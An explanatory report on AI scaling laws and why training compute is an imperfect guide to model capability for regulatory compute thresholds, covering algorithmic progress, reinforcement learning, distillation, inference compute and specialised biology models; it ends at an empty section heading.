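A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 1/2, the loss is 0.69, and if p was 1/10, the loss is 2.3. The pretraining loss is the average over a large amount of text that the model was not trained on. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss. A loss of 2.1 is a perplexity of about 8, equivalent on average to choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

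In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a formula that researchers still build on:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited data. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs.

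In this example, E = 1.7, A = B = 400, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which are round numbers close to the 2022 fit. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, the second term is 0.159 and the third is 0.274, so the loss is 2.133. The table shows the effect of multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten, and then by ten again.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Loss above E |
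|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.133 | 0.433 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.917 | 0.217 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.809 | 0.109 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss that training can remove.

The formula also shows why total compute is a good guide to loss even when developers divide it differently between model size and data. If a developer spends the 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the second row on a model with only 10 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, the loss is 1.935, which a balanced run could have reached with about 60 percent of the compute. Spending the same compute on an unusually large model with little data, such as a trillion parameters and 200 billion tokens, gives a worse loss of 2.007, which a balanced run could have reached with a tenth of the compute.

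More recent experiments suggest that the relation between compute and loss differs from one model design to another. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a study that compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Loss fell with compute for both, but faster for transformers. To reach the same loss, a transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The constants in the formula therefore depend on the design and the kind of data. The largest of these experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, ten million times less than the EU's threshold.

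The evidence for the largest models comes from the companies that build them. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in December 2026, after OpenAI had published its own. Both companies' charts show loss falling over time, but they plot it against dates rather than compute, so they don't test the formula. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) does report that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, though loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

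### From loss to test scores

A lower loss does not guarantee a better score on a particular test. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced part of the difficulty of predicting scores to the incorrect options in multiple-choice tests.

The usual scoring program marks a multiple-choice question right if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other option. Suppose a small model gives 2 percent to the correct option and 1 percent to the most probable wrong one, with the rest spread over other words. A larger model gives the same two options 6 and 7 percent. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer because it gives that answer three times the probability, but it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a researcher has to predict the probabilities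 of the wrong options as well.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's compute and its result. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when they measured the result as the log-probability of the correct answer. When they compared that probability with those of the wrong options, only 40 percent did. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

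These are correlations for single questions. A test score averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, and much of the irregularity cancels out.

### Models trained alike

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from compute. They trained models at Apple in 130 experiments and tested them on 12 benchmarks. With 20 tokens per parameter, the scores followed

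−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the share of questions the model gets right (corrected for guessing where necessary), C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. If a hundredfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, for instance, a score of 50 percent rises to 71 percent and then, after another hundredfold increase, to 84.

The formula, fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The error ranged from 0.5 points on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Predicting the loss first, and then the scores from the loss, was less accurate because the errors of both steps added up.

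These are good predictions, but the largest run used only about 1/250 of the compute set as the EU's threshold. At least one prediction covered a larger run. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average result on a programming test from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broader measure of capability, shows a similar pattern. It combines a model's results on at least four tests into one score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents the method, which makes no assumption about how capability changes with compute, so any correlation between the two comes from the data.

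Meta's first LLaMA models, from February 2023, are convenient for checking whether training compute predicts capability. Meta trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 4.2 × 10²² | 91.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 7.8 × 10²² | 96.5 |
| LLaMA-33B | 2.8 × 10²³ | 105.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 109.0 |

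Across the four models, the correlation between the logarithm of compute and the score is 0.997, and the score rises 16 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Four models is a very small sample, and the correlation is lower, at 0.91, for the four Llama 2 models that followed. The gain per tenfold increase also changes. Between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, compute rose almost fivefold, but the score rose by less than 3 points.

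### How good a model could be

Most developers train a model further after pretraining, and some do it much better than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how high scores can go for a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and, for each of six tests, fits a curve meant to lie above 98 percent of the scores.

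The curve rises steadily with training compute, but among the raw pretrained models, one trained with more compute often scores lower than one trained with less. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve is at 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 56 percent on MMLU-Pro (exam-style questions in many subjects) and 54 percent on hard competition mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues checked the method by fitting the curve to models from one period and applying it to models from the next. The share of new models below the curve differed from the intended 98 percent by an average of 2.2 percentage points. A flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6 points, so knowing the compute helped modestly. The curve stayed in about the same place over time on four of the six tests, but in mathematics new models kept rising above it.

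An upper limit is more useful to a regulator than an average because it shows how capable a model below the threshold could be. The mathematics result shows that an estimate of this limit can go out of date within months.

### Models from different developers and years

The relation is much looser across the whole industry. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores overall, and a little under half among models from ten major developers.

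Training compute still had a large effect. On average, a tenfold increase would raise a score from 30 percent to 49 percent. Among the major developers' larger models, which are the ones near legal thresholds, the same increase would raise it only to 41 percent.

Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to compute. They mainly compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their period, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute and scored 85 percent, compared with 30 percent for Llama 2 70B. According to their equation, the extra compute alone would have raised the score even more, but GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models.

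This strongly supports the view that developers need a lot of compute to lead the field. However, the 80 to 90 percent figure is a share of one leading model's score, not a correlation. It isn't comparable with the 32 percent, which concerns the differences among all 809 models.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest correlation across developers. For leading models, compute explained at least 91 percent of the variation in two general measures of capability, a correlation of at least 0.95. But a model counted as leading only if no model with less compute had beaten it. Scores in such a group cannot fall as compute rises, so the selection itself guarantees much of the correlation.

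Their tests of actual predictions are more informative. Using 38 models, they fitted their methods to the older ones and predicted the scores of newer leading models. Predictions from compute had a typical error of 12 percentage points, or 10.5 when they first predicted a general capability score and worked from that. Apple's error of 2 points was for models trained alike and only slightly larger than those already tested. A model's release date was a better predictor than compute, with an error of 8 points using the same two-step method. That is plausible because newer models benefit from better methods as well as more compute.

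Models trained with more compute also tend to complete longer tasks. The group METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and whether models can complete them. The 2025 forum analysis *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* used METR's data and found that models trained with ten times the compute could complete tasks about five times as long.

### The spread in numbers

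Epoch AI publishes training compute in one table and ECI scores in another. Ten models have a figure in both of the tables used here, which date from before 2026:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 119.5 |
| Llama 3-8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 116.6 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 125.5 |
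| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 122.2 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 119.1 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 125.1 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 120.9 |
| GPT-4 (June version) | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 121.9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 127.7 |

The correlation between the logarithm of compute and the score is 0.56, so compute explains 31 percent of the variation in scores. That is almost the same share as in the much larger set of 809 models.

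DeepSeek-V2 used only slightly more compute than Llama 2-70B but scored 12 points higher, which is more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Other pairs of models have nearly equal scores despite large differences in compute: GPT-4 used 10 times as much as Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1-70B used 8 times as much as DeepSeek-V2, and Llama 3-70B used 18 times as much as Gemma 2 9B.

Some of this spread is error in the data. The developer stated the compute for only one of the ten models, Llama 3.1-405B. The other nine figures are estimates. Most are probably close, because the developers published the number of parameters and tokens. The figure for Mistral Large comes from a report of what the company spent, and GPT-4's could be anything from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. (Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates for only 16 of their 809 models, but these include some of the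 largest. Their main results hold without them.)

The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives a range of 116 to 129 for DeepSeek-V2 and 96 to 117 for Llama 2-70B, so the true gap could be much smaller than 12 points. Barry (2026) has since revised the method in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, so current scores may differ slightly.

In the three pairs above, training compute differs by a factor of 8 to 18 for a given ECI score. This is similar to the spread among supercomputers. For a given HPL speed, HPCG speed differs by a factor of 14 between the most extreme machines on the HPCG list.

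But training compute is a weaker guide to a model's capability than HPL speed is to HPCG speed, because extreme cases are more common among AI models than among supercomputers. HPL speed predicts HPCG speed to within a factor of two for 85 of 100 machines. Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute to do as well as one at the 90th percentile, even after they had allowed for the developer and the release date. Two models that a company released at about the same time, with equal training compute, could therefore score 30 and 60 percent on MMLU-Pro. On a mathematics test, the less efficient model needed 186 times as much compute.

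### Why a wide gap is still informative

A spread of 41 in efficiency matters less when two models differ more in compute. Among the 809 models, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. The table uses the spread of 41 to estimate the chance that the model with more compute is the more capable of two, assuming that efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The last column shows the chance that the supercomputer with the higher HPL score is also faster on HPCG.

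| Ratio between the two | More compute, more capable | Higher HPL, higher HPCG |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 87% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 99% | Over 99% |

A twofold difference in HPL speed predicts a supercomputer's usefulness about as well as a tenfold difference in training compute predicts an AI model's capability. The AI figures somewhat overstate how well compute predicts capability, because the spread of 41 leaves out differences between developers and between years.

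On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI found that the scores of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, doubling the compute would add about 3.6 points, barely more than the margin of error of about 3 points on many individual scores.

The correlation also depends on the range of models included, as Epoch AI points out for comparisons between tests. The ten models in the table differ in compute by a factor of 88 at most, which is one reason their correlation is only 0.56. The correlation would be much higher for a group that ranged from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP, even if compute were no better at distinguishing between two similar models.

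For a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, this means that a model trained with 10²³ FLOP is very unlikely to be more capable than a typical model above the threshold. But by the same calculation, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP has about a one in four chance of being more capable than a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

These odds apply to models of the same generation. A new way of training can let a model outscore one trained with far more compute. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 137 on the ECI, and Mertens and colleagues use an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for its training. Seven months later, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 145 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thousandth as much. Even if the estimate for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, it used about 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

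## Why equal training compute can give unequal capability

Equal training compute gives unequal capability mainly because developers keep learning to get more out of each operation. Legal compute totals also leave out some of the computation that makes a model useful, such as the training of another model it learned from or the computation used to answer a question. A fuller count could include part of this, but it would not correct for better methods, which produce more capability from the same number of operations.

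### Better methods and better data

Suppose an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a given loss and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²³. Researchers call that a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Such a gain can come from a better model design, a better rule for adjusting the parameters, or better training text. If a developer removes spam and duplicated pages, for example, the model learns more from each remaining token, while the compute per token stays the same.

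The gains compound. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer can match a 10²⁶ FLOP model three years later with 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute that matches a 10²⁶ FLOP model after three years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
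| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

Several estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three of them. Epoch AI calculated that the compute needed halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold, and a study of open models found about threefold.

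A review by Epoch AI found a much wider range of estimates, from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. That guess covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining.

The 60-fold figure describes how fast followers catch up. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI risk. The analysis takes a score on an index of tests, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measures how fast the compute falls over time. It then averages over many score levels, weighting them by judgement. One question in the forum discussion was whether a few unusual models had produced the result. Score levels without those models still show falls of 16- to 26-fold a year. One participant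 thought 60-fold too high for catch-up and threefold too low, which seems about right. At 60-fold a year, matching a 10²⁶ FLOP model would cost a few hundred dollars after three years.

The estimates differ so much partly because few models have both a known training compute and a score on a test that stayed useful for years. Lines drawn through a handful of models can give absurd results, including an estimate of 30,000-fold a year. More elaborate statistical approaches have to assume, for instance, that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that this assumption could make an estimate as much as nine times too high. Developers also train for the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

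OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from the scores of other GPT models that this improvement required an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year. Threefold is a cautious figure for setting a threshold. Even at that rate, after about two years a developer can use a tenth of the compute to match a model that was just above a fixed threshold, so the threshold becomes much laxer.

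### How much of the gain depends on scale

A method may save far more compute in a large training run than in a small one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example of a method that halves the compute needed at 10¹⁵ FLOP and cuts it by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If most algorithmic progress were like this, small developers would have gained much less than the yearly rates suggest, and models trained with far less compute than a threshold would be less of a worry.

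Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) present the best evidence for this view in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which contains the comparison of transformers with LSTMs described in the last section. To explain an earlier estimate that pretraining had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, they trained small models with and without particular improvements. Together, the improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of less than ten. The gains also overlapped, so the combination cut compute by a factor of only 7.9, rather than the 21.7 that multiplying the separate savings gives.

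Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the switch to transformers and, after 2022, a better balance between model size and data. The benefit of both changes grows with compute. They extrapolate a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2017 and 2023. Transformers account for a factor of 352 and rebalancing for 3.7, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else.

The weak point is the extrapolation from very small experiments to runs of 10²³ FLOP. The experiments also leave out the effect of better data, which Epoch AI suspects is large. In the year before its review, models improved without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that improvement more easily than methods that need scale do.

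Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the effect near a legal threshold is modest. In the comparison with LSTMs, the transformer's advantage shrank by a factor of about 2.6 for each tenfold cut in compute. If a new method depended on scale that strongly and reduced the compute needed by a factor of 10 at 10²⁶ FLOP, it would still reduce it by a factor of almost 4 at 10²⁵. The transformer dates from 2017, and developers above and below the legal thresholds already use it, so it cannot explain why the capability corresponding to those thresholds has changed since 2023.

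A company's own efficiency figures may exaggerate what a smaller developer would gain. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses how companies calculate these figures, using invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, and reports a gain of about 3.3. If it used the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might match that model with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5. A regulator worried about models below the compute threshold needs the lower figure, because it measures the gain at the scale of those models, but companies rarely publish either.

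As training methods improve, developers can train a more capable model with the same compute. Counting compute differently would not fix this, because the reported figure is already correct. The threshold has to fall over time, but the rate of improvement is uncertain, so it is hard to write a schedule into law in advance. If the law divided the threshold by three each year but methods improved tenfold a year, the threshold would be about 37 times too high after three years.

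### Reinforcement learning

RL has changed the relation between training compute and capability more abruptly. The clearest evidence comes from the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. Pretraining loss does not depend on RL, so if two models have the same loss but different test scores, the difference must come from something after pretraining.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures from the charts. The scores use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two companies measured loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within the same company.

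| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The three Claude models have the same loss, but their capability scores span more than 10 points. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, whose loss was clearly lower. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of OpenAI's four models but ranks third in capability.

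RL probably explains most of these gaps, but o1 and o3 also spend much longer on each answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet can do the same when a user asks for it. The table therefore shows the combined effect of everything that came after pretraining, and it cannot separate the effect of RL from that of the extra time.

The extra compute was small at first. Epoch AI estimates in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that the reasoning training for o1 took less than 10 percent of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. It scored about 10 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition before RL and 71 percent after 8,000 steps. Its base model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. RL added about a fifth as much, bringing the total to 3.9 × 10²⁴. By the loss formula in the previous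 section, using the RL compute for more pretraining instead would have removed less than 3 percent of the avoidable loss.

Laws such as the EU's and California's already count RL, so the operations are in the total. The trouble is that the total gives them the same weight as pretraining operations. A regulator could in principle weight them more heavily, as the old export formula weighted arithmetic by precision, but it would have to find the weight. The o1 model gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o. In Meta's first LLaMA family, a tenfold increase in compute was worth 16 points, so the gain corresponds to roughly nine times the pretraining compute. If RL added a tenth, each RL operation did the work of at least 80 pretraining operations. Between the two larger Llama 3.1 models, the gain per tenfold increase was only about 4 points, and at that rate the weight would run into the tens of thousands.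 (Some of o1's gain came from longer answers, which lowers both figures.)

The weight must also fall as developers use more RL. In 2025 Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, RL compute that started at a tenth of pretraining compute would catch up in about five months. After that, it could keep growing as fast only if total training compute did too, and developers would already have made the gains that need the least compute.

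Forecasters disagree about how much of the recent acceleration in AI comes from RL. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance with research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation, which is that large-scale RL may have arrived at OpenAI and Anthropic at different times. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same once, in late 2025. The two accounts partly overlap, since METR also thought that other factors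 had mattered more in late 2025. In both, the amount of training compute plays little part in the acceleration.

Pretraining loss has become harder to interpret. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of its progress came from training after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Capability scores have not sped up nearly that much, according to 机器之心. OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text from its own codebase, so part of the change could be an artifact of that sample.

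Within one company over a short period, lower loss can still go with higher capability. 机器之心 gives the loss and capability score of seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased, and the correlation between the two is −0.95. Some of that correlation arises because both loss and scores improved over those months. But it suggests that the large mismatches come from a change in training, when one model has had a lot of RL and another has had little. Once every leading model gets a lot of RL, pretraining may again explain much of the difference between them.

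### Distillation and synthetic data

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from which token came next. In distillation, a "student" model also learns from the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model gave to every possible token. If a sentence continues with "dog", the teacher might have given "dog" a 50 percent chance, "cat" 30 percent and "theorem" almost none. The student gets much more information from each token without using more compute in its own training run.

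DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. That 3 percent includes only the student's compute, not the compute used to train the teacher or to run it over the student's text to get its output probabilities.

Suppose a student model with 10 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, and its teacher model, with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion. Training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, and running the teacher takes 2.

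| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| The above, and running the teacher over the student's text | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| All of the above, and training the teacher | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |

The same student model can be far below the EU's training compute threshold, just below it or well above it, depending on which compute is counted. According to Epoch AI, current policies typically count only the student's own training run.

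Gaps of this size exist between real models. Meta used Llama 4 Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion training tokens, to help train the smaller Maverick, with 17 billion active parameters and about 22 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training compute was 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Behemoth, above the EU's threshold, and 2.2 × 10²⁴ for Maverick, below it. Google distilled Gemma 2 9B from a larger model, which helps explain why it scored 3 points more than Llama 3-8B in the last section's table with 60 percent of the compute.

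Synthetic data is similar, except that the student trains only on the text the other model wrote, not on its probabilities. A developer can therefore use any model that answers questions, including a competitor's. Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on such text, with help from GPT-4o. Epoch AI puts the compute for generating the data at about 25 percent of phi-4's pretraining budget and calls this an extreme case. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating the data took around 2 × 10²³ more. Neither figure includes the compute used to train GPT-4o, without which the data would have been much worse.

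The EU Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, while the revoked American order did not, but it is getting harder to decide what to count. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used models to write training environments for Kimi K2, including tasks, tools and marking schemes. Developers also use models to filter and rewrite ordinary text. In reinforcement learning, a separate reward model often scores the answers, and training and running it can take a lot of compute that no total includes.

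Counting compute more fully would help more here than with any of the other causes, because the missing compute exists and someone could add it up. But adding the teacher's training compute to the student's has two drawbacks. First, if a company distils 20 small models from one large teacher, each inherits the teacher's full total, even those too small to do much, so a rule that counted this way would produce many false positives. Second, a developer whose model learns from someone else's usually can't find out how much compute went into the teacher. Companies keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) notes in its account of the compute that Anthropic disclosed in December. AI-written text is also widespread on the web now, so almost every new model has learned a little from models that its developer could not name.

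### Compute spent on answering

A trained model can do better by working longer on a question. It may write out its reasoning and check it, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model fixes a software bug in 5 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. The extra attempts help only if something can identify the working fix. Automatic tests can often do this for software, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan.

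Researchers have measured how much training this extra work can replace, and the answer depends on the task:

| Task | Effect of more inference compute |
|---|---|
| Hex, a board game | 15 times the inference compute replaces 10 times the training compute |
| Easy and medium mathematics questions | A small model can beat one 14 times its size |
| The hardest mathematics questions | Little gain; the larger model does better |
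| Software bugs with automatic tests | 250 attempts instead of one raise the score from 16 to 56 percent |

The Hex result comes from a 2021 study by Andy Jones, who trained many players of different strengths and varied how long they could search ahead. It comes closest to giving a consistent exchange rate between training compute and search compute, since the same trade-off held across a wide range of compute. The mathematics results come from a 2024 study by Charlie Snell and colleagues, who compared models at equal total compute. The small model did better on questions it could already sometimes answer, and when it had relatively few questions to answer.

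Bradley Brown and colleagues, also in 2024, ran the software experiment with a DeepSeek model. After 250 attempts, the score reached only 56 percent because there were many bugs the model almost never fixed. With a 16 percent chance on every bug, it would have fixed practically all of them. More attempts help only with abilities that a model already shows occasionally.

In an earlier review for Epoch AI, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson found several techniques that reduce training compute about tenfold in exchange for using 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer. The reduction can be larger when solutions are easy to check.

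Whether the trade saves compute depends on how many answers someone needs. Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 10¹⁵ per answer. At the exchange rate for Hex, a developer could get the same quality from a model that takes 10²⁴ to train and 1.5 × 10¹⁶ per answer. The smaller model saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training and uses an extra 1.4 × 10¹⁶ per answer, so it takes less compute overall up to about 640 million answers. A company with many customers would pass that number quickly. A group that wanted to break into one computer network would need far fewer answers, so it has the most to gain from a model that stays below the threshold.

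Tools have a similar effect with no extra training. OpenAI's o3 does much better with tools, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, makes the underlying model more capable by connecting it to files and other programs. Epoch AI points out that people increasingly use models as part of systems like this.

Researchers disagree about how much of the recent progress comes from inference. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's view that inference has been the main driver, along with a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If Ord is right, progress should soon slow to its rate before 2024, and many of the new abilities are expensive to use because the user pays for the extra compute on every task.

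A single model has a range of capabilities for the same training compute, because users can spend anything from a fraction of a cent to thousands of dollars on inference for a task. Adding inference to the training total would not work, because the developer has to report its figure before users decide how much to spend. A sensible safety test gives the model a generous inference budget and good tools, since a test with short answers and no tools would underestimate what a determined user can get from it.

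### Small models for one field

Training compute is at best a proxy for general capability. A model that does only one task needs no compute to learn unrelated subjects such as French or tax law, so it can lead its field with very little training compute.

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) built to predict the shapes of proteins, is the standard example. A protein's folded shape largely determines what it does. In a 2020 contest, the model's median error was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, while the next best entry's was 2.8. DeepMind trained it for about 11 days on 128 processor cores, each with a peak of roughly 6 × 10¹³ operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, that comes to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/3,000 of the EU's threshold. GPT-3, also from 2020, used about 100 times as much training compute and could not do the task.

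A narrow field makes this possible for several reasons. The data is compact, since a protein is a string made from 20 kinds of amino acid. Decades of laboratory work had produced well over 100,000 known structures to learn from. DeepMind also built knowledge of the problem into the design, for example by having the model compare a protein with its evolutionary relatives. Amino acids that touch tend to change together over evolution, so this comparison gives strong clues to the protein's shape.

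Biology models have since grown. The larger version of Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. That is 22 times the biology threshold in the revoked American order but less than a quarter of the EU's general threshold. AlphaFold 2's training compute would have been about one-thirtieth of the biology threshold.

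In 2025, researchers used Evo genome models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses are harmless to people and may help treat infections that resist antibiotics. Similar skill with human viruses would be dangerous, so the developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Two genome models trained with equal compute could therefore pose very different dangers, depending on whether their training data include such viruses.

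A genome model gives its user only a sequence of letters. Someone still has to make the virus and get it to work, which takes skill and equipment. General models may matter more for beginners, because they can explain procedures and help when something goes wrong. A general model can also operate a specialised one for the user, and then the danger comes from the two together, even though one of them may have been trained with very little compute.

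Counting compute more completely wouldn't help with specialised models, since their total is still small. A lower threshold for each sensitive field is better than nothing. It works for models like Evo 2, whose developers increased capability partly by scaling up. But a threshold low enough to include models the size of AlphaFold 2 would also cover much harmless academic work, where a training run costs a few thousand dollars. In such a field, a model's training data and what it can produce are more informative than the amount of compute used to train it.

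### Whether the largest runs still lead

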